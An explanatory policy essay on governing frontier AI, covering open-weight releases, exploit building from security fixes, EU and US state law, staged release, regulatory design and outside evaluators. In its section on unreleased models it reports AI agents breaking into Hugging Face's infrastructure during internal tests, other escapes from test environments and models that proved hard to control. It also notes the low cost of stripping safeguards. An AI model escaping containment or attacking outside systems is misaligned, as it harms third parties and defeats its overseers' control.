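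In April 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too good at building cyberattacks for a general release and gave it only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Less than five months after this limited release, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which is almost as capable as Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index.

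Finding a flaw protects no one until a fix reaches the affected computers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the days between when a fix for the Firefox browser is published and when users receive it. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the published fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A head start helps defenders less if they use it to publish thousands of fixes that users install slowly, because each published fix can also show attackers where to look.

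The head start also gives the developer a good deal of power, because it chooses which defenders to help. Z.ai argues that makers of open-source software and small security teams should have the same tools, according to Baptista and Chen. One incident supports this argument. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after safeguards on American models prevented them from helping.

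Preparation suits cybersecurity better than biology, since a country can't design, test and distribute a new vaccine in three months.

### Where the law can still act

Governments have the most legal power over the decision to release a model's weights. They can require tests, a notice period or government permission before release, and violations would be easy to detect because the weights would be public. But governments have less power over foreign developers. Moonshot and Z.ai are Chinese companies, so China can stop their releases, while the US and the EU can only restrict what the companies do in American and European markets.

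After publication, most people get the weights from a few hosting sites, mainly Hugging Face. A government could order these sites to remove a model or check who downloads it. This would keep out casual users, but people who already have the files can share them elsewhere, as happened with DeepNude in 2019.

Regulators have more control through computing power, because the largest open models do not fit on a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. A top consumer graphics card holds 32 gigabytes, so a user would need 88 cards just to store the model. Most users therefore rent computers from a cloud company, which can identify its customers and close their accounts. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs, but it had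 not finished the rule when President Biden left office a year later.

A cloud company can check a customer's identity more easily than it can monitor what the customer's model is doing. Many hospitals and businesses choose open models to keep their data private, and they would object to having their use inspected. Control through cloud companies also weakens over time, as people become able to run more capable models on their own hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

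Deployers, the organisations that put a model to use, are easier to govern. If a bank scores loan applications with an open model, regulators can find it, fine it or revoke its licence, and the law can hold it to the same standard as a bank that uses a closed model. Individual users are also subject to criminal law, but they are harder to find. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes models on criminal forums that are built for cyberattacks and run on private machines, where no cloud company can see them.

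After a model's weights are released, the law still has considerable control over businesses that use the model openly, but much less over criminals who run it in secret. The last chance to prevent harm by these criminals, rather than punish it afterwards, may be when the developer decides whether to release the weights.

### What the EU exempts

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts providers of open general-purpose models from several duties. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights, architecture and information on how to use it, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The provider then does not have to write technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

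The exemptions exist because publication already gives outsiders much of what the documents would contain. But outsiders cannot tell from the weights what data a model was trained on, so providers of open models must still publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines define "open" narrowly. A licence does not qualify if it bars commercial use or requires very large companies to ask permission. Meta's Llama licence has the second restriction, so Llama is not open in the Act's sense even though its weights can be downloaded. A provider that charges for the model also loses the exemptions.

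These exemptions also exclude models that pose systemic risk, usually because their training passed the 10²⁵ threshold. Providers of such models have the same duties as closed developers. A separate exemption covers finished AI systems under open licences, but not high-risk uses, banned practices or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots. An open-source program that sorts job applications will therefore have to meet the high-risk rules once they take effect.

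These limits are sensible, but some of the duties fit open models badly. A developer can't easily report incidents on computers it can't see. If the AI Office orders a company to withdraw a model, the company can delete its download page but not the copies people have already made. The rules also largely don't cover small changes by others. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only after using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing safeguards would take far less than that, given Palisade's estimate of $200.

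The Act's strongest duties for open models apply before release, when the developer can still change the model or decide not to publish it.

### Release in stages

Staged release is a compromise between publishing the weights immediately and never publishing them. The developer first lets selected testers use the model or offers access through its own servers, looks for serious problems, and publishes the weights later. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months while it watched for misuse.

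Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, and gave selected security partners access during that time. It acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were released. In October, Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service and promised to release the weights by November 4. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot also deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before publishing it. AISI still found the model comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in simulated attacks on networks.

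Two weeks is enough time to find some flaws in a model, but too little for the world to prepare for its release. In the earlier hospital software example, where repairs took 70 days to reach every hospital, a two-week head start would cut the exposure from 67 days to 53. A delay of several months would cut it much further, and the public would still eventually get the weights and most of the benefits of openness.

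The delay is also of limited use unless the developer is prepared to cancel the release. Neither Chinese company appears to have committed to cancelling if tests gave a particular result, and a developer under commercial pressure has reason to read an unclear result favourably. Testing would matter more if an outside body had the power to postpone publication.

Competition is a harder problem. If five developers can build equally capable models and four of them wait six months to release theirs, everyone can still download the fifth developer's model on the first day. A government can impose a waiting period on every developer in its territory, but a delay that covers Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon would need both China and the United States to agree.

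## What can a central authority do that dispersed actors cannot?

A government can make every developer in its territory wait, which no company, customer or volunteer can do. The case for central authority depends more on such powers than on speed, so a slow authority may still be worth having if nobody else can do its job.

### Harm to people outside the bargain

When a company sells access to a model, the sale can harm people who never agreed to it, such as a patient whose records a criminal steals with the model's help. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. Because the company and its customer don't suffer the harm themselves, they tend to spend too little on preventing it.

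Courts can make a company pay for harm its model has caused, but only up to what the company owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and a $50 million programme of safety work would halve that chance. The work would save the public an expected $500 million, ten times its cost. It would save the company only an expected $5 million, because the company cannot lose more than it is worth. Owners who care only about money would skip the work unless an authority required it.

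One careless developer can also undo the precautions of the rest. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this kind of problem with an island where each landowner builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the neighbours build. Similarly, if three companies hold equally capable AI models, a thief will steal from the one with the worst security, however much the other two spend on theirs. A central authority can set a minimum security standard for every developer, at least within its own borders.

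### Why competitors cannot slow down alone

Suppose two companies have finished similar models. Each can spend six months on safety tests or release its model now. The table shows what each choice is worth to them, in billions of dollars.

| | B tests first | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests first** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A releases now** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

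Suppose companies A and B can each release an AI system now or test it first. If B tests first, A earns $4 billion by releasing now and $3 billion by testing. If B releases now, A earns $1 billion by releasing now and nothing by testing. B faces the same choice, so both release now and earn $1 billion each, although they would have earned $3 billion each if both had tested. A promise to test doesn't help, because each company gains by breaking it. If a central authority fined companies $2 billion for skipping the tests, a company that released now would make $2 billion or lose $1 billion, depending on what the other did, and testing first would be the better choice in both cases.

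An industry insider quoted by Fortune (2026) said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) gives an example from a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department over military use of Claude. Hours after the department cut its use of Claude, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. In September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments connected to a proposed slowdown, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

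But companies do sometimes slow down alone. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed its Astra model after finding that it posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That same month Anthropic, usually the more cautious of the two, said its most capable models needed no pause if it followed its own safeguards. OpenAI's delay cannot have been very long, since the public was using Astra by the autumn.

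A company that fears a disaster or damage to its reputation may value releasing alone at 2 instead of 4. If both companies did, each would prefer to test as long as it trusted the other to do the same, and a private auditor they both trusted might be enough to provide that assurance. The case for compulsory testing is therefore strongest where the reward for releasing first is large and the harm falls mostly on outsiders. Even willing companies may need a government's help, because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back products.

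A private auditor sees only what the company agrees to show, whereas a state can demand documents, question staff under oath and order a model off the market. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, stresses in a review essay that states keep formidable powers of this kind, but that a few private firms decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards (Chesterman 2026, *Architecture Without an Architect*). An authority may not know when to order a model off the market if it has no experts of its own.

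### Who bears the delay?

A slow regulator harms different people depending on what the law allows during its review. Suppose a company finishes a model on January 1 and the regulator needs until the end of June to judge it. A safe model would bring the public $60 million of benefits a month, while a dangerous one would do $540 million of net damage a month until the regulator removed it.

| Rule | Cost of the delay if the model is safe | Cost of the delay if the model is dangerous |
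|---|---|---|
| The company may sell until the regulator bans the model | None | $3.24 billion of damage |
| The company may not sell until the regulator approves the model | $360 million of lost benefits | None |

With these figures, pre-market approval is the better rule if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 10%. A spam filter is far less likely to be dangerous and would do far less damage if it were, so requiring approval for it would waste time.

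The rule also changes how the company behaves. If it can sell until the regulator acts, it earns money during every week of delay, so it has reason to answer the regulator's questions slowly. If it needs approval first, it has reason to send complete evidence early, as drug companies do. But requiring approval may worsen officials' incentives. The public blames them for approving a dangerous product, but hardly anyone notices the benefits lost when a good product is delayed, so they tend to be too cautious.

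Drug-style review is hard to apply to AI because models change so quickly. A medicine can stay the same for decades, but Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so a six-month review of Fable 5 would have ended after Fable 5.2 came out. A regulator would have to decide which updates need a fresh review. Reviewing every update would keep the public on old models, while reviewing only a few could let a dangerous change reach the public unexamined.

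### When is it better to wait?

In *The Value of Waiting*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the best response to the pacing problem, where technology outpaces the law, is often to leave the gap open. He borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A mining company that has the right to dig, but no duty to, can wait to see what happens to the price of copper. A regulator with unused powers can likewise act now or wait until it knows more, but it loses that choice if it regulates hastily.

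Suppose, for example, that a safety rule would cost companies $100 million that they could never recover. There is a 50% chance that the danger is real, in which case it will do $300 million of damage without the rule. Acting now would prevent an expected $150 million of damage, for a net benefit of $50 million. Suppose also that waiting a year would settle whether the danger is real. The government could then avoid imposing the rule if it was a false alarm, but would have to accept any damage done during the year.

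If a real danger would do $40 million of damage in that year, the rule would still prevent the other $260 million. Waiting is then worth $80 million, which is half the difference between $260 million and the rule's $100 million cost, so it beats acting now. If the year's damage would be $200 million, waiting is worth nothing, because the rule would cost as much as the remaining damage. Waiting and acting now are worth the same if the year's damage would be $100 million.

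The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that the same logic can favour caution. People can postpone building a dam, but they cannot restore the valley once they have flooded it. Similarly, nobody can recall an AI model's weights once they are published, while a legislature can repeal a bad rule, though the EU's experience suggests that this takes effort. A developer that waits before publishing also keeps the option to publish later.

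Rinehart responds to worries about delay by arguing that American regulators already have plenty of tools. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection, product recalls and the courts. This is a good answer for faulty products and discrimination. He also says detection matters more than prevention for existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), which is much less convincing because detecting a catastrophe is useful only if somebody can still stop it.

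Waiting is the better policy when the harm in the meantime is small or repairable, the rule would be hard to undo, and regulators will learn something useful by waiting. Acting early is better when a single event could do most of the damage, or when companies hold the evidence and will not share it, so the government would learn little from waiting a year. Rinehart's reasoning even supports some early rules. A duty to report incidents costs little, a legislature can repeal it, and it produces the knowledge that a waiting regulator needs.

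### Capture, abuse and mistakes

Companies have good reason to try to win over an authority that can stop their products. Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. AI looks especially exposed. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, notes that large technology companies have much of the expertise and inside information that good rules require, and an interest in rules that protect their lead. He cites a 2020 review by Cihon and colleagues, which found that decentralised institutions may be harder to capture.

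The results can be very bad when a regulator delegates safety checks to the company it oversees. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Dispersed regulation doesn't remove the risk of regulatory capture, because a company can put its effort into one friendly state and operate from there. A large company's support for a law is weak evidence of capture. Rinehart, for example, thinks Meta backs federal rules on children's apps mainly because one law is cheaper to follow than many. A legislature can make capture harder by exempting small developers, publishing test results and paying inspectors well enough to keep them. But it cannot easily give officials the knowledge of engineers at the leading labs, so capture is a serious risk for any AI regulator.

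A government may also abuse its power. The dispute in which OpenAI stepped in began when Anthropic asked the military not to use Claude for lethal decisions or domestic mass surveillance. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that warns government buyers to avoid a supplier. A government that also licensed models would have had another way to punish the company.

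Written criteria, published reasons and a quick appeal to a court would limit such abuse, and so would a licensing body that the president could not direct. An official who can only delay a model's release also has far less power to abuse than one who can use the model. Refusing the state any such power would leave the decisions to company executives, who are also unelected.

A central authority's mistakes also affect everyone under it. In February 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent laboratories a faulty Covid-19 test, while the FDA's emergency rules barred most of them from using their own tests without its permission. The FDA relaxed the rules on February 29, after weeks of very little testing in the country. People probably died because approval came late. South Korea also had a central regulator, but it approved a private company's test on February 4. The American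 failure is therefore stronger evidence against a badly designed approval rule than against approval by one body.

An AI regulator could limit the harm from such delays by requiring approval only for the few models that might cause a catastrophe. Someone waiting for a new AI model can usually keep using the last one, whereas a patient waiting for the first treatment for a disease has no alternative. Delays would do more harm if new models were themselves discovering treatments.

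### One project, or one agency for the world?

Some proposals go beyond regulation and would bring the development of the most capable AI into a single project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The programme would aim to reach human-level AI before China.

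A single national project would end the race between domestic companies and could protect its models with military-grade security. But the government would then be supervising itself, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did when it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split up the commission in 1974 after years of complaints about this conflict of interest. Whoever controlled a single AI project would also hold more power than any regulator or company does now. The project would not end the race between countries, and might speed it up.

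Supporters of an international body usually want to model it on one of three existing institutions, all of which Chesterman discusses. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses scientific evidence, and the United Nations already has a similar panel for AI. CERN, the European physics laboratory, lets many countries share equipment that none would buy alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

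Only a body like the IAEA would restrain anyone, and that approach works less well for AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a container. They could also count the AI chips in a data centre, but it would be harder to tell what the chips were computing, and copying an AI model produces nothing they could weigh. The IAEA also depends on governments' consent. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

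Governments have shown little interest in building anything so ambitious. Chesterman writes that when UN members discussed AI at a summit in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for it. He thinks major changes in world institutions need a crisis, as when the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led to the creation of the IAEA, though the agency opened only in 1957, twelve years later.

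The treaty that protects the ozone layer is a more hopeful precedent. Governments signed it in 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Only a few companies made most of the harmful chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no harmless substitute to sell.

Chesterman would keep global rules narrow. He thinks existing law on human rights and faulty products can handle much of the harm that AI does, but that the world lacks "red lines" against AI that humans could not control or contain.

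### What the United States and China agreed

A strict national rule may let a foreign rival take the lead. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

How much a rule would reduce the American lead over China depends on what it requires. In early December the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the best public American one. A 30-day safety test before each release would use up about a third of that gap if the company had to stop all other work, but much less if it kept developing its next model. Stronger protection against theft would help preserve the lead. A year-long halt to training would eliminate it unless China halted too.

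The two governments did talk about AI twice that autumn. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) listed an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the same two measures, but said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term the Chinese list does not use. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that it was unclear which kinds of incident the channel would cover and what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the summit's working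 groups for keeping disputes from escalating.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not launch major military action by itself. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement. It reports Xi's view that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not present this as a joint commitment. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

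Trump and Xi were further apart on civilian AI. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes the leaders left unresolved.

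The official Chinese accounts of the two meetings mention no limits on training or releasing models, common tests or inspections, so the talks do not yet change the choices in the payoff table. They may still prevent a war or a panic if an AI system does something that one government mistakes for an attack by the other. Such cooperation does not need trust. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can have a security interest in it without sharing its best models or slowing its own work.

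### Models that never go on sale

Most of the rules discussed so far apply when a company sells or publishes a model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) gives reason to think this may be too late. More than two dozen sources told Axios in November that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some think training should stop. The sources are anonymous and some may want to influence their employers' decisions, but neither company's published reply disputes the main facts.

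Companies already rely on models they do not sell. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company had no plans to release it.

Such models can harm outsiders even when no customer uses them. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure during internal testing in 2026. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes from test environments, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their evaluations while they added safeguards.

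A rule on release covers misuse by customers, which may be the larger danger for models that help with hacking or biological weapons. But it doesn't cover escapes during testing, theft of the weights, or misuse by the company's own staff, and it might even make these dangers worse. If approval takes six months, a company can use the model in that time to build the next one, moving further ahead while the public waits.

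The EU's AI Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to address the internal use of frontier models in their safety plans and to summarise for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. However, the state cannot forbid the use.

To do more, an authority would first have to know that an unreleased model exists. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, dealt with this by requiring companies to report very large training runs, whether or not they meant to sell the resulting model.

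## Would many rule-makers keep up better than one?

If a single authority is slow, captured or unwilling to act, nobody else can step in. Under polycentric governance, several independent bodies have overlapping authority and none is in charge. Supporters think this is safer because one body may act when the others don't. The idea owes most to Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009.

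### What Ostrom found

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom studied whether people who share a resource need a central authority to stop them from ruining it. On a shared pasture, each herder gains by adding a cow, but all the herders bear the cost of the lost grass. Many scholars had concluded that only a government or a private owner could prevent overgrazing. Ostrom compared communities that shared pastures, fisheries, canals and groundwater. Some had managed these resources by themselves for centuries, and others had failed.

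The Swiss village of Törbel was one of the successes. Under a rule from 1517, no villager could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily count each other's cows, and the official who fined an offender kept half the money.

Ostrom's earlier research on American police forces suggests that the best size for an organisation depends on its task. In the 1970s she and her colleagues found that small departments generally patrolled the streets at least as well as big-city forces in similar neighbourhoods, but that larger organisations were better at running crime laboratories. Testing whether frontier models can help with weapons is more like running a crime laboratory, since it needs rare skills and expensive equipment, while handling complaints about a hiring tool is more like street patrol.

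Ostrom identified eight features that the lasting arrangements had in common. Frontier AI shares some of them only in part.

| Feature | Törbel | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows who may use the resource | Only villagers could graze cows | A few companies train the models, but anyone can download open ones |
| People affected by the rules help to write them | Villagers voted | Companies have a large say, and the people a model might harm have little |
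| Monitoring is cheap | Neighbours counted cows | Outsiders can't see unreleased models |
| Penalties fit the offence | Fines for extra cows | Some state laws carry fines, but voluntary pledges carry none |
| Higher authorities respect local rules | The village kept its own rules for centuries | Members of Congress have tried to override state AI laws |

AI companies may also have less reason than herders to accept limits, because much of the harm they cause can fall on outsiders, while herders who overgraze damage their own livelihood. There may also be no chance to adjust the rules after an AI catastrophe, whereas a village that allows too many cows one year can allow fewer the next.

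Ostrom applied her ideas to a global problem in a 2009 paper on climate change, which argued that cities, states and countries need not wait for a world treaty before cutting emissions. She acknowledged that polluters might move to places with weaker rules. Chesterman accepts that polycentric governance allows experiments and lets institutions learn from each other, but thinks the term is an optimistic description of today's fragmented international efforts on AI.

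### American states as experiments

Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a single state could try a new policy without risk to the rest of the country. State legislators do copy each other's AI bills. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI closely followed a Connecticut bill that had failed that spring. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. Texas legislators started with a similarly broad bill but passed a much narrower one after businesses objected. New York's governor brought the RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53 before signing it.

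Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein count this kind of copying as a strength of the American approach. But these legislators were copying laws that had not yet taken effect, and Colorado postponed its law before it could apply. The legislators had no results to learn from, so they were responding to arguments and lobbying.

Courts have supplied some evidence on whether many rule-makers keep up better than one. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that required online platforms to block deceptive election deepfakes. Other states could learn from the ruling without defending such a law themselves.

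Companies complain that they have to follow many different laws. Most differences between these laws inconvenience a large developer but don't prevent it from complying with all of them. For example, a company that reports every safety incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. The laws would conflict if one state made companies keep chat records for five years and another made them delete the same records after one.

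The cost of complying with many states' laws falls hardest on small companies. Suppose that 20 states pass AI laws and that complying with each takes $200,000 of legal work a year. The total, $4 million, would be 0.04% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but half of annual revenue for a start-up with $8 million. States can reduce this problem with exemptions. California's SB 53, for example, applies its main duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

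### Should Congress override the states?

Federal law can override, or "preempt", state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove that part. By November, Republican lawmakers were seeking support for a similar measure (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the one President Trump signed in December told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

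The bipartisan House draft of June 2026 offered more in return for its three-year override of state laws. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the override as covering laws on AI development. In return, the draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours and that unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

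Supporters of preemption have a good argument about democracy as well as cost. A company usually sells the same model in every state, so a strict law in California may determine what people in Ohio can buy, although they cannot vote in California. National security is also a federal responsibility, and state governments have no intelligence services to tell them what foreign hackers can do.

Opponents reply that Congress has no general AI law to replace the state laws. A ten-year ban on enforcement would have left a gap much longer than any rulemaking described earlier. Supporters of the June draft could answer that it included audits, which neither California nor New York had required, so the choice depends on how good the federal replacement is.

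Congress could instead set a minimum standard and let states go further. For decades the Clean Air Act allowed California to set stricter limits on car exhaust than the federal ones, and other states could adopt either California's limits or the federal ones. Carmakers therefore faced at most two standards instead of fifty.

By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a ban on state AI laws nor a general AI law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' victory in the November elections, but thinks a federal standard could follow.

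States have acted sooner than Congress, but the EU, another central authority, applied its duties for general-purpose models five months before California's SB 53 took effect. States can also bind a developer that refuses to cooperate. The penalty is fairly mild, however, because SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

### Soft law and company pledges

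Thierer begins his case for soft law in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* with the failure of Congress and the agencies to keep up. He cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68% of federal regulations had never been updated, though an old rule may still work well. He calls soft law and decentralised governance the second-best option, but makes an exception for existential risks, which he thinks need more immediate attention from regulators.

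Gary Marchant, who set out the early case for the pacing problem, later worked with Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez to collect 634 soft-law programmes on AI published worldwide between 2001 and 2019 and check each against more than 100 criteria. Marchant writes in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. Governments had set up more of the programmes than any other type of organisation.

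The sample predates ChatGPT and includes everything from ethical principles to guidelines for self-driving cars, so it is weak evidence of how frontier developers behave. A later study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on pledges they had made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on this measure.

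Those scores cover only what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent security that it kept secret would also have scored zero. The results show that the public often couldn't tell whether companies had kept their promises, not that most companies had broken them.

Companies can make pledges quickly. Seven companies made the first ones in July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release and two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied. But a pledge does not bind companies that refuse to sign, and signatories can usually withdraw.

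Other bodies can sometimes give soft law more force. Marchant's example is stem-cell research, where leading journals publish work only by scientists who follow agreed standards. Insurers can refuse to cover a company that ignores good practice, and courts can treat an industry's own principles as the standard of care when somebody sues. He admits that guidelines work less well when following them reduces profits, which is often the case with AI safety.

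A legislature can also make companies keep their own promises, as California did when SB 53 turned developers' published safety plans into legal duties.

### Regulators that companies hire

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want to combine a government's power to compel with the speed of private companies. They proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The system would work as follows:

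1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private organisations, which may be businesses or nonprofits, work out ways to achieve those outcomes and apply for licences to regulate.
3. The government licenses several of them in each field.
4. Each company in the field must choose one, pay for its services and follow its rules.
5. The government checks the results and can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a private regulator that fails.

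One private regulator might inspect a carmaker's software while another monitors its cars on the road. They would compete to find cheaper and less burdensome methods, but both would have to meet the same accident limit. Either could change its tests without a government rulemaking.

A market for private regulators would take time to create. A legislature would have to pass a law, and officials would have to set the outcomes that regulators must achieve and examine the applicants. Some recent bills would have states license AI auditors, but no such market yet exists for frontier models. Once one existed, private regulators could update their methods faster than an agency, and the law would require developers to have a regulator.

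The proposal suits frequent harms much better than rare catastrophes. If self-driving cars have hundreds of accidents a year, officials can soon see which private regulator is doing badly. But suppose one private regulator leaves a 1% annual chance of an AI catastrophe and another leaves 0.1%. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years is about 90% under the first and 99% under the second, so both would probably have perfect records even though one allowed ten times the risk.

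For catastrophic risks, the government would therefore have to judge private regulators by other evidence, such as how well models resist attempts to remove their safeguards. *Regulatory Markets* acknowledges that governments would need the technical expertise to evaluate the regulators' results. Under the proposal, a government would need fewer experts because it would oversee a few regulators instead of every company, but those experts would still have to understand the models.

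### Evaluators inside the companies

Late in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside evaluators to their offices, as both had promised in September. This form of private oversight needed no new law. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made his promise after details emerged of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems.

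Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the METR team's access on October 15. OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on November 16. The terms of these arrangements differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
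| **Access** | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk team, with exceptions such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and conversations with approved employees | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and selected safety tests |
| **What the company can keep out of a report** | Information in categories agreed beforehand, with Anthropic deciding what belongs in them | Confidential information, and anything employees say that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |

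The details of Anthropic's exceptions come from a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Under this arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, and METR can say what access it received.

OpenAI's terms give assessors less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn what employees worry about. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits OpenAI for choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to,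 but criticises it for retreating from the pledge.

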